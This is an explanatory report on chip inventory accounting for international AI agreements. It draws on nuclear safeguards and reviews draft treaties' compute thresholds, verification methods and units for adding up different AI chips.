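# Chip Inventory Accounting as a Basis for International AI Agreements

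## What chip accounting is and what it borrows from nuclear safeguards

Under chip inventory accounting, a state declares how many AI chips it holds on an agreed date, records every chip it gains or loses afterwards, and lets inspectors compare the records with the hardware. No such scheme exists yet. Researchers have proposed it since 2023 as a basis for international agreements that would limit the computing power used for AI or pause the development of the most capable systems. They modeled it on nuclear safeguards, the reports and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check what states do with their uranium and plutonium.

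Chip accounting is needed because states distrust each other. If the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, each might gain by secretly continuing while the other stopped, and each would know this. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes that an inspected state will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that weak checks also tempt a state with little wish to cheat, since it may break the limit for fear that its rival already has. Both therefore look for something an outsider can observe. Hardware is a better candidate than algorithms or data, which are easy to copy and hard to track.

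An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. These chips exchange data with their neighbours much faster than gaming graphics cards do, so thousands of them can work on one model together for weeks or months. Google trained its 2022 language model PaLM on about 6,000 chips over two months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use tens of millions of chips as powerful as the H100 and draw 5 gigawatts, about what the largest nuclear power plants supply.

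Counting these chips is feasible mainly because they are expensive and very few firms can make them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A facility with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts. Most buyers are therefore data-centre operators, who keep track of their equipment anyway. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps of the AI chip supply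 chain have only one to three firms.

Outsiders have already made a partial count. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, some are in China and some belong to smaller known companies, but between hundreds of thousands and a few million have no known owner.

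In a hypothetical example, a state lists 1,000,000 AI chips in its baseline declaration, the first full statement of what it holds. Over the next year it makes or imports 300,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 20,000. Its book inventory, the stock that should exist according to the records, is now 1,230,000. Inspectors then find that the physical inventory, the stock actually there, is 1,228,500. The state has to explain the difference of 1,500 unaccounted-for chips.

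Suppose the same state had kept another 100,000 chips in a warehouse and left them out of the baseline. The inspectors would still find 1,500 chips missing, and a thorough explanation of those 1,500 would close the case without anyone inspecting the warehouse. A declaration can be correct, meaning everything it lists is true, without being complete, meaning it lists everything it should. Nuclear inspectors worked mostly on correctness for their first two decades under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the consequences are the best available evidence of what a chip ledger could do.

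### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The agency concentrates on material for a practical reason. Getting hold of weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in building a bomb, while the design and assembly are relatively simple. In Baker's description the routine runs as follows:

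1. The state reports every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and certain waste sites.
2. Facility operators keep accounts of the material in each area of the plant and of what moves in and out. The state passes these accounts to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon, and also at random times. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Quick, rough measurements of many containers catch a large theft from a few of them. Precise measurements of a random sample catch small thefts from many.
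4. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals preserve the result of the last count. If nobody has opened a store, nobody needs to count it again.
5. When the figures disagree, the agency asks the state to explain, repeats the measurement or requests a special inspection. If it still cannot verify that the state is complying, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, with no need to prove a diversion.

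Inspectors measure only some of the material. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance that its checks would detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb.

The system relies on declarations by the states under suspicion, but Baker argues that detailed reporting requirements still help, because a state with something to hide then has to tell detailed lies, which are easier to catch. He gives the example of Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also cancelled the rest of the delivery after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA later judged that the building was very likely a secret reactor.

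The legal basis for the routine is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, a standard text from the early 1970s that each NPT state without nuclear weapons signs with the IAEA. The agreement covers what the state declares. If the IAEA suspects a secret site, it can ask for information or request a special inspection, but in practice it does so only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. So the IAEA does not certify that a state with only this agreement has no undeclared facilities.

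The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement from 1997, gives the agency some ways to look for such facilities. States that accept it must also report on mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can go to these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, can take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. The protocol is voluntary, and many states have not accepted it.

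### What inspectors caught and what they missed

In a 2023 review, Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, in some fifty years and across dozens of countries with nuclear plants. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never did. No state had acquired nuclear weapons while a party to the NPT, although seven had pursued them; North Korea announced its withdrawal before it had a bomb.

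But the same review also reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards, which did not reveal them. Iraq went furthest, running part of its programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The programme came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. According to accounts of the 1970s negotiations, this gap arose partly because negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would spot secret plants and report them, that few states could master the whole fuel cycle alone, and that governments would never accept inspectors roaming the country.

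The clean record at declared sites is probably due in part to the poor record elsewhere, because a government that wanted a bomb had an easier option than stealing material from a store full of cameras and seals. Accounting was valuable because it made the declared route unattractive, but fifty years without a diversion does not show that it caught cheats.

It is harder to judge whether the Additional Protocol closes the gap. Baker calls the protocol nearly untested, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it. Inspectors there took samples at three suspect places and found man-made uranium particles at all of them, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning the details. In its report for 2021, the agency said it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had undeclared material or activities.

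The agency also depends on others for leads. It has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly through tips from national intelligence services, and in Iraq it was using special powers from the Security Council after the war. This account relies on public sources, which would not include well-kept secrets. Baker thinks there are few such secrets, because states that succeed in building a bomb usually want others to know.

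### From a chip directory to draft treaties

Shavit's main concern was chip-use verification, which means checking what chips compute. He proposed that each chip keep a log of its activity, so that inspectors could read the logs of a random sample and tell with high probability whether the owner had trained a forbidden model. This works only if inspectors sample from a complete list of the owner's chips, since an owner who hid a third of them could train on those and show inspectors the rest. Shavit therefore added a form of chip accounting, a directory of who owns each chip, which an international consortium of governments would maintain.

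The directory would track chips from the factory onward. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer, and Shavit thought that monitoring their production lines would give a reliable count of the chips made. A chain of custody would then cover the silicon through cutting and packaging, with the latest holder responsible for anything that went missing. When a finished chip reached its buyer, the directory would record its unique number under the buyer's name, and the buyer would report any resale or damage. Shavit acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his plan needed, and that governments might never locate some of them. These untracked chips would set a minimum size for the training runs that anyone could verifiably detect.

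Baker worked out the accounting in an appendix to his nuclear study. He lists the ways a state could hide chips from the accounts and matches each with checks that have close precedents in arms control. A factory might under-report its output, so inspectors would put instruments on the machines and watch the exits. A data centre might secretly ship chips elsewhere, so inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. A state might claim to have destroyed chips that it kept, so inspectors would attend the destruction. To find undeclared data centres, he proposes satellites, monitoring of equipment purchases, informants and inspections of suspected sites.

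Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large hidden stock and tentatively judges the whole system highly reliable. He bases that judgement on analogy, since nobody has tried the system on chips, and he presents it as a demonstration of feasibility, explicitly not as a policy proposal. He argues that any chip at an undeclared location must either have been produced secretly or have left a declared location. This assumes that every declared chip entered the account when it was made, which would not be true of chips already in private hands when the account opened. Today there are millions of those.

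Later authors use the ledger in different ways. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors record the identifiers of the chips in a data centre and check them against the declared inventory. They cite the IAEA's seals as the nearest precedent. Belfield would make the ledger a condition of trade, so that states that fail to meet agreed safeguards could not import the most advanced chips, much as the NPT restricts nuclear exports to states outside safeguards. He thinks a registry could begin with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta).

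The most complete version so far is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100-equivalent expresses any AI chip as a multiple of the H100. To find existing chips, the parties would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, power data, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. Some form of ledger is now close to standard. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 and found that seven included a registry of chip locations and six included tracking of chip production.

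### Three tasks, and the part a ledger plays in each

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory explain the purpose of chip accounting by starting from the principle that wherever there is enough computing capacity to break the agreement, that capacity must be under control. This requires moving new chips from the factory into monitored facilities, finding the chips that already exist, and ensuring that the chips in monitored facilities do nothing forbidden.

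A ledger is most useful for tracking new chips. It records each one as an addition, and inspectors can check the additions against total production because few factories make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to stay manageable for some years, and if tracking ever failed, governments could halt production at those factories. A ledger is much less useful for monitoring how known chips are used. Inspectors can learn from it which machines to examine and where they are, but not what they are computing.

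The ledger is weakest for existing chips. Most would enter it through the baseline declaration, and a state could omit some. Undeclared chips are harder to find in smaller data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks odd for a building of its size, and satellites can pick it out. One with 1,000 uses cooling equipment of a kind also found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. They concede that the 10,000 figure comes from a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. Epoch AI could name the owner of 78% of the world's frontier AI chips but had identified the buildings that house only 15%, though it had looked only for large sites.

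If every new chip is entered in the account, the search for hidden chips has to happen only once, when the agreement begins. The opening balance is therefore far more important than any later one.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Baker sees no obvious equivalent in AI to the physical traces that nuclear inspectors rely on. Enriching uranium scatters particles that an inspector can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, which is how the IAEA found evidence of undeclared activity in Iran. The nearest equivalents for AI are heat and electricity demand, which are hard to distinguish from the background at the sizes just described.

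Chips also become obsolete. Belfield argues that this makes them hard to stockpile, because each generation is out of date within a few years and a developer who stops buying falls behind. Shavit likewise expects older, untracked chips to matter less with time. This would be an advantage over plutonium, which does not become obsolete in storage, but it depends on better chips continuing to arrive. Under an agreement that froze production, a hidden stock would lose its value much more slowly. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so the same hidden chips could do more each year.

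Nuclear technology and AI chips both have large civilian uses, and IAEA safeguards exist because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel and bomb material. An inspector can measure a batch of uranium's enrichment level, but a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that ran a translation service. Nuclear inspectors never had to establish what a piece of equipment had calculated, so safeguards offer no model for that part of verifying an AI agreement.

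Chip accounting also differs from nuclear safeguards in scale. The IAEA inspects roughly 700 facilities that need a full inventory, and it made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Using rough estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, Baker concluded that inspecting the relevant ones would be no more of a burden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the power draw of about 100 H100s. Most of these have nothing to do with AI, but inspectors would have to know which ones. Whether the nuclear workload is a fair guide depends on how small a cluster the agreement has to cover.

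Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material. Nuclear material often comes as powder, pellets and scrap, so every measurement carries some error and a thief can take a little from many containers. A chip is a single object that is either present or missing, and it can carry a number. This makes missile treaties a closer precedent for the ledger than the IAEA's work on bulk material. Under the INF Treaty, START and New START, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) told each other where their missiles were, updated the list as they destroyed them and sent inspectors 10 to 28 times a year, mostly to count items and measure their lengths. Several of these treaties used serial numbers to stop either side from swapping one missile for another.

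A chip's identifying number is only useful, though, if nobody can transfer it to another object. An owner could put a copied label on a dead circuit board, sell the real chip and still pass a visual count. Shavit therefore asks for an identifier burned into the chip and protection for its encryption keys, since anyone who stole the keys could forge the chip's records.

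## Deciding whether to limit the stock of chips or their use

An agreement built on a chip ledger could cap any of four quantities: the chips a state holds, the chips its factories make, the computing speed at one site, or the computation used in a single training run. Each cap would require different evidence from the ledger.

A cap on holdings limits only a state's total number of chips, so inspectors don't need to know what the chips are used for. If the limit is 1,000,000 chips and a state declares 990,000, inspectors must establish that it has no more than 10,000 undeclared chips.

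A cap on production would limit how many new chips are added to the inventory. Inspectors could check it at a small number of factories without entering a data centre. It would not affect existing chips, though, and the national stock would keep growing as long as factories made more chips than owners scrapped.

If an agreement caps computing speed at a single site, location becomes the most important entry in the inventory. Moving 5,000 chips from one building to another leaves the national total unchanged but could break the rule.

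Of the possible limits, a cap on training runs is the least directly related to what a ledger records. The ledger must show that no unlisted group of chips is large enough for a forbidden run, and someone must also check what the listed chips compute. Proposals measure the size of a run in operations (FLOP) and the speed of hardware in operations per second (FLOP/s), which are easy to confuse.

### Converting chips into computation

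A simple relation connects the stock of chips to their use:

F = N × f × u × T

Here F is the number of operations in a training run, N the number of chips, f the rated speed of each chip in operations per second and T the duration of the run in seconds. Utilisation, u, is the share of the rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

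An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them at 35% utilisation perform about 5.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so they would need about 5.7 years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the same 16 chips. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast, and their draft treaty counts each 8-bit operation in full. Treaty drafters have good reason to use this shorter estimate, because a cheat would choose the number format and try hard to keep the chips busy.

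Rearranging the relation gives N = F / (f × u × T), the number of chips needed to finish a forbidden run by a certain date. That number is the natural starting point for defining a significant quantity of chips.

### The limits in existing proposals

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set numerical limits. The other four deal with methods of verification and leave the limits open. Besides the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the four are:

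- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, who want governments to be able to halt large training runs worldwide;
- *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for twenty years;
- *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

The table uses the limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's appendix, corrected where the original proposals differ. The last column applies the relation above to H100s at 35% utilisation.

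| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Oversight of training runs above | Limits on speed (operations per second) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> (10<sup>23</sup> for further training of older models) | 10<sup>22</sup> (approval and monitoring) | 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, outside monitored sites | 370 |
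| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup>, as an example | None | 10<sup>20</sup> for a cluster, as an example | 3,700 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> (licence) | Licence above 10<sup>17</sup>, ban above 10<sup>19</sup> | 370,000 |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> (reporting) | Reporting above 10<sup>18</sup>, ban above 10<sup>20</sup> | 370,000 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10<sup>25</sup> as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. They leave the actual limit to an expert panel that would meet regularly to revise it. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless list the figure as a strict ban.

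The appendix also describes Aguirre's lower limits as a licensing regime, whereas his chapter uses them to trigger quarterly reports. Unlike the other rules in its column, his upper speed limit caps the rate at which an AI system computes its outputs. *Keep the Future Human* defines this rate as the computation behind the next output divided by the time between outputs. A large data centre could comply while serving thousands of slow systems, so an inventory of its chips could not be used to determine whether anyone had broken the rule.

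The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* may matter more than its limit on training runs. If the speed limit applies to a single site, 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second allows about 10,000 H100s, which at 35% utilisation would need nine years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

The two limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so the lower one requires a much more complete ledger. A secret cluster of 370,000 H100s, enough to break the higher limit, would draw roughly 370 megawatts and be extremely difficult to hide. A cluster of 370, enough to break the lower limit, would fit in four shipping containers. A violator who could wait a year would need only about 91,000 chips for the higher limit and 91 for the lower one. Inspectors might miss even a cluster of 91,000 if its owner concealed it well, so a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> is not entirely safe against a patient state.

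Miotti earlier favoured a lower number. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which he drafted with a co-author, would ban development at 10<sup>24</sup> operations or more and regulate it from 10<sup>21</sup>.

Scher and colleagues defend their low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. Their limit is below the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and they chose it partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They call their numbers best guesses. A lower limit makes inspection harder, because each tenfold cut means inspectors must be able to find clusters one-tenth the size.

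### Use limits inside monitored sites, a stock limit outside

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines both kinds of limit, restricting what people may do with chips inside declared facilities and how many chips they may keep together elsewhere.

The treaty would ban training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> operations or more and require no approval for runs below 10<sup>22</sup>. Before a run between those limits, the developer would submit the training code and an estimate of the operations, and provide supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

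The separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can try to stop people from improving them substantially.

The stock limit applies to any "covered chip cluster", which the draft defines as a group of chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, work on a task together or are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to move every such cluster into a declared facility or declare the facility where it stands. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was and accept monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster might have to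 move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The threshold of 16 chips is a compromise. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the 10<sup>22</sup> limit, so an owner could run an unapproved training job of that size. A banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> would take two years, which makes it impractical. Very few private individuals own 16 such chips. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce because small clusters are difficult to find, although the treaty's technical body could reduce it to eight.

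The 16-chip rule limits the size of each cluster but not the national total. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would have 1,600 chips, enough to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three weeks if they could work as one machine. Slow connections between the sites hinder this, and the draft restricts research into training methods that could overcome the problem. The rule therefore depends on research restrictions that counting chips cannot verify.

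The draft's register covers only clusters above the limit, so a company that sold a 1,000-chip cluster to 63 small firms would remove every chip from it. The draft forbids splitting a cluster to escape the rule, but states could not tell from the register alone whether the 63 buyers were genuine. States would promise "reasonable efforts" to monitor such sales. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they expect few loose ones to remain once states have catalogued the clusters. But a national account that has to balance would need at least a record of where the loose chips went.

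This proposal is the only one of the eight that requires states to consolidate their chips into monitored sites. It does so because today's chips lack security features good enough for remote monitoring, so inspectors need physical access. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features secure enough against a state that cheats covertly would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year or more since. They see no other feasible option at present except destroying the chips.

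Consolidation also makes it easier for others to respond to a violation, because they know where the chips are and can disable them. The version of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, mentions destroying the chips if a state persists in violating the treaty. A government that expects to need its data centres in a crisis may see this as a reason not to declare some of them.

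### Checking what declared chips compute

To verify how chips are used at declared sites, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors and tamper-proof cameras there and use instruments to record power use, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what each group of chips was computing, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

Some restrictions would make it easier to monitor how chips are used. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. If inspectors limit a data centre to slow network cables, its owner can still offer a chatbot to the public but cannot train a large model. If no method gave inspectors enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring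 known sites is a solvable problem largely because of this last resort.

Checking for dangerous uses of finished models would be harder. The draft focuses on training because its authors judged that the models of August 2025 could not yet help much in building superintelligence. They warn that if capabilities keep advancing before an agreement begins, verification could become far more expensive or impossible.

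Views differ on how well chips could enforce limits on their own use. Aguirre argues that current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version of remote control, similar to the features that lock a stolen phone. A regulator could license a chip for a fixed number of operations, or restrict which other chips it can connect to. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass such controls today. They may disagree because they have different adversaries in mind. Controls that hold against a company, which fears lawsuits and depends on its supplier for updates, may fail against a government that has the chips in its own laboratory, and an agreement between rival states has to plan for that.

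A chip inventory counts only the chips themselves, but it can be confused with "compute accounting." In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use that term for accounting for the working time of chips that a state has already declared. Aguirre uses it for adding up the operations behind each AI model.

Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator can document 7.1 million, used for running existing models, approved training and maintenance. Inspectors count all 10,000 chips, so the inventory balances. But at 35% utilisation, the 100,000 undocumented chip-hours amount to about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The operator would reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit after eight such months without moving any chips.

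### What each kind of limit costs

Stock limits are simpler to check than use limits, since inspectors can count chips without learning anything about the owner's software or customers. But a stock limit would have to be very low to prevent a forbidden run by itself. To keep a state from reaching 10<sup>24</sup> operations within a year, the cap would have to be about 90 H100s in total, which would come close to abolishing AI chips. For 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the cap would be about 90,000 H100s per state, still a small fraction of what the large technology companies already own.

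The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. SALT I, their 1972 agreement, froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles. Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, but not spare missiles or warheads stored indoors. The 1963 test ban likewise left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect.

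The United States and the Soviet Union could freeze their numbers of missile launchers without harming either economy, because launchers have no civilian use. A similar cap on AI chips would mostly restrict translation services, drug research and other work that the agreement is not meant to stop. The launcher freeze also left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. START, signed in 1991, limited warheads as well, to 6,000 on each side.

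Better algorithms create a comparable gap in AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a 90-day run that needs 370 H100s today would need 14 in three years, fewer than the draft would allow in an unmonitored building. Use limits have the same weakness, since a run just under 10<sup>24</sup> produces a more capable model each year.

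Chip limits can do little about the research behind these gains. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, an amount he considers effectively undetectable. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so confirming them takes larger clusters that are easier to notice, which would slow a covert programme but not stop it. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit each time a model matched an earlier level of performance on a broad set of tests with less computation. Each reduction would require a more complete chip inventory.

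The main advantage of use limits is that they let civilian work continue. But they require foreign inspectors in data centres more or less permanently, and they leave the capacity for breakout in place. A monitored site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about eight hours if its government expelled the inspectors. The other parties would know at once but would have little time to respond.

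Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled both the existing chips and the chip factories, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to keep the chips, because they believe verification and a credible threat of enforcement would be enough to deter violations, and because the chips are useful. As a partial safeguard, their draft agreement would let its governing council cap annual chip production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. Most AI chips last only a few years, so the cap would gradually limit the total stock, and inspectors could check it using the same production records that feed the ledger.

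## Choosing a unit that adds different chips together

A cap of 90,000 H100s is easy to apply to a country that owns only H100s, but large countries own many kinds of AI chip. American data centres also use Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Chinese ones use Huawei's Ascend chips and slower chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. To get a national total, an inspecting body has to add these together, and counting chips can mislead. Broadcom, which has TPUs manufactured for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter but twice the total computing power, because a larger share were newer models.

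Even a plain count needs an agreed definition of one chip. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors. Each Blackwell package contains two dies (pieces of finished silicon), and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Huang was counting dies, so customers had received 3 million packages. If one state counted dies and another counted packages, they could honestly declare totals that differed by a factor of two for the same stock.

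How good a chip is also depends on the task. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025), arithmetic speed usually limits training, while inference, or running finished models, depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory. Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same logic die and do arithmetic equally fast. But the H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

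### The candidate units

Total processing performance, or TPP, comes from US export controls. The Commerce Department adopted it in 2023, in a rule that the Federal Register published as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × L

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × L. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and L is the length of the numbers in bits. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. Huawei's Ascend 910B performs 320 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 320 × 16 = 5,120. If a chip's TPP differs between number lengths, the highest value counts.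 The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon.

US officials already add up TPP across shipments. Export licence applicants must state the total TPP for each item, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Since January 2026, companies seeking to sell H200-class chips to China must also certify that the TPP they ship to China and Macau is less than half of what they ship to US customers (law firm summary on Mondaq, 2026).

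Researchers more often use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses the rate for "dense" operations, not the higher rates that manufacturers quote for calculations where the chip can skip zeros. It chose 8-bit numbers because the big AI companies now widely use them for both training and inference.

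TPP and H100-equivalents usually give the same ratios between chips, because a chip can normally process twice as many numbers when they are half as long. Nvidia's newest chips are an exception. The B300 performs three times as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 1.5 times higher at 4 bits, while its value in Epoch AI's H100-equivalents stays the same. The Institute for Progress estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US would gain 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if both sides used 8-bit numbers, and 49 times as much if American companies made full use of 4-bit ones.

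Operations per second are the simplest measure of speed, but the figure means little without a number format. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had fast networks, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits but only 50,000 at 8 bits.

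US law now uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory, as a second test. A 25% tariff from January 2026 applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, with another band for faster chips. The H200 falls in the lower band, while the H100 has the same TPP but too little bandwidth to qualify.

Power draw is the only one of these units that outsiders can estimate without opening a server. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the maximum power each can draw continuously, and notes that a whole data centre uses roughly twice that total. Ansari calls power a coarse proxy because climate models and financial simulations also use a lot of it. He found no published study of how often a power-based test would mistake other work for AI training.

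### Three equal batches

Suppose there are three batches of 100,000 chips each: Nvidia H100s, Nvidia H20s (a slowed-down variant of the H100 for the Chinese market), and Huawei Ascend 910Cs. The table gives the figures for a single chip of each type.

| Chip | TPP | Speed relative to an H100 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Bandwidth relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 1.00 |
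| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,480 | 0.79 | 3.2 | 0.96 |

The figures for the 910C are the least certain. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, found estimates of 780 and 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the table uses 780. They found no published 8-bit rate and assumed it was about twice the 16-bit rate. The 910C's bandwidth is calculated from the Institute for Progress's estimate that the H200 has 50% more bandwidth.

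An H20 therefore counts as about a seventh of an H100 by TPP and more than one H100 by bandwidth. A test described on the developer site BestHub gives some support to the bandwidth figure. In it, a single H20 ran a language model with 13 billion parameters about 1.1 times as fast as an H100. The H20 took longer to process the user's question, which requires a lot of arithmetic, but produced the answer faster. This is one test of a small model, and the result may not hold for the largest models, which have to be spread over many chips.

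Now give the H100s to Country A, and both the H20s and the 910Cs to Country B.

| Unit | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| TPP | 1.58 billion | 1.48 billion |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 94,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 335,000 | 720,000 |

Country B has twice as many chips and more than twice the bandwidth, but slightly less computing speed. Even with the higher estimate for the 910C, Country B is behind on speed, at 96,000 H100-equivalents. It could close the gap by buying about 42,000 more H20s.

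### Why each side would want a different unit

Under a cap, each state wants its own chips to count for as little as possible. Country B would reject a plain count because an H20 would count as much as an H100. A plain count would also encourage both states to replace slow chips with fast ones. Country A could swap its 100,000 H100s for 100,000 TPUv7s and more than double its computing speed without exceeding the cap.

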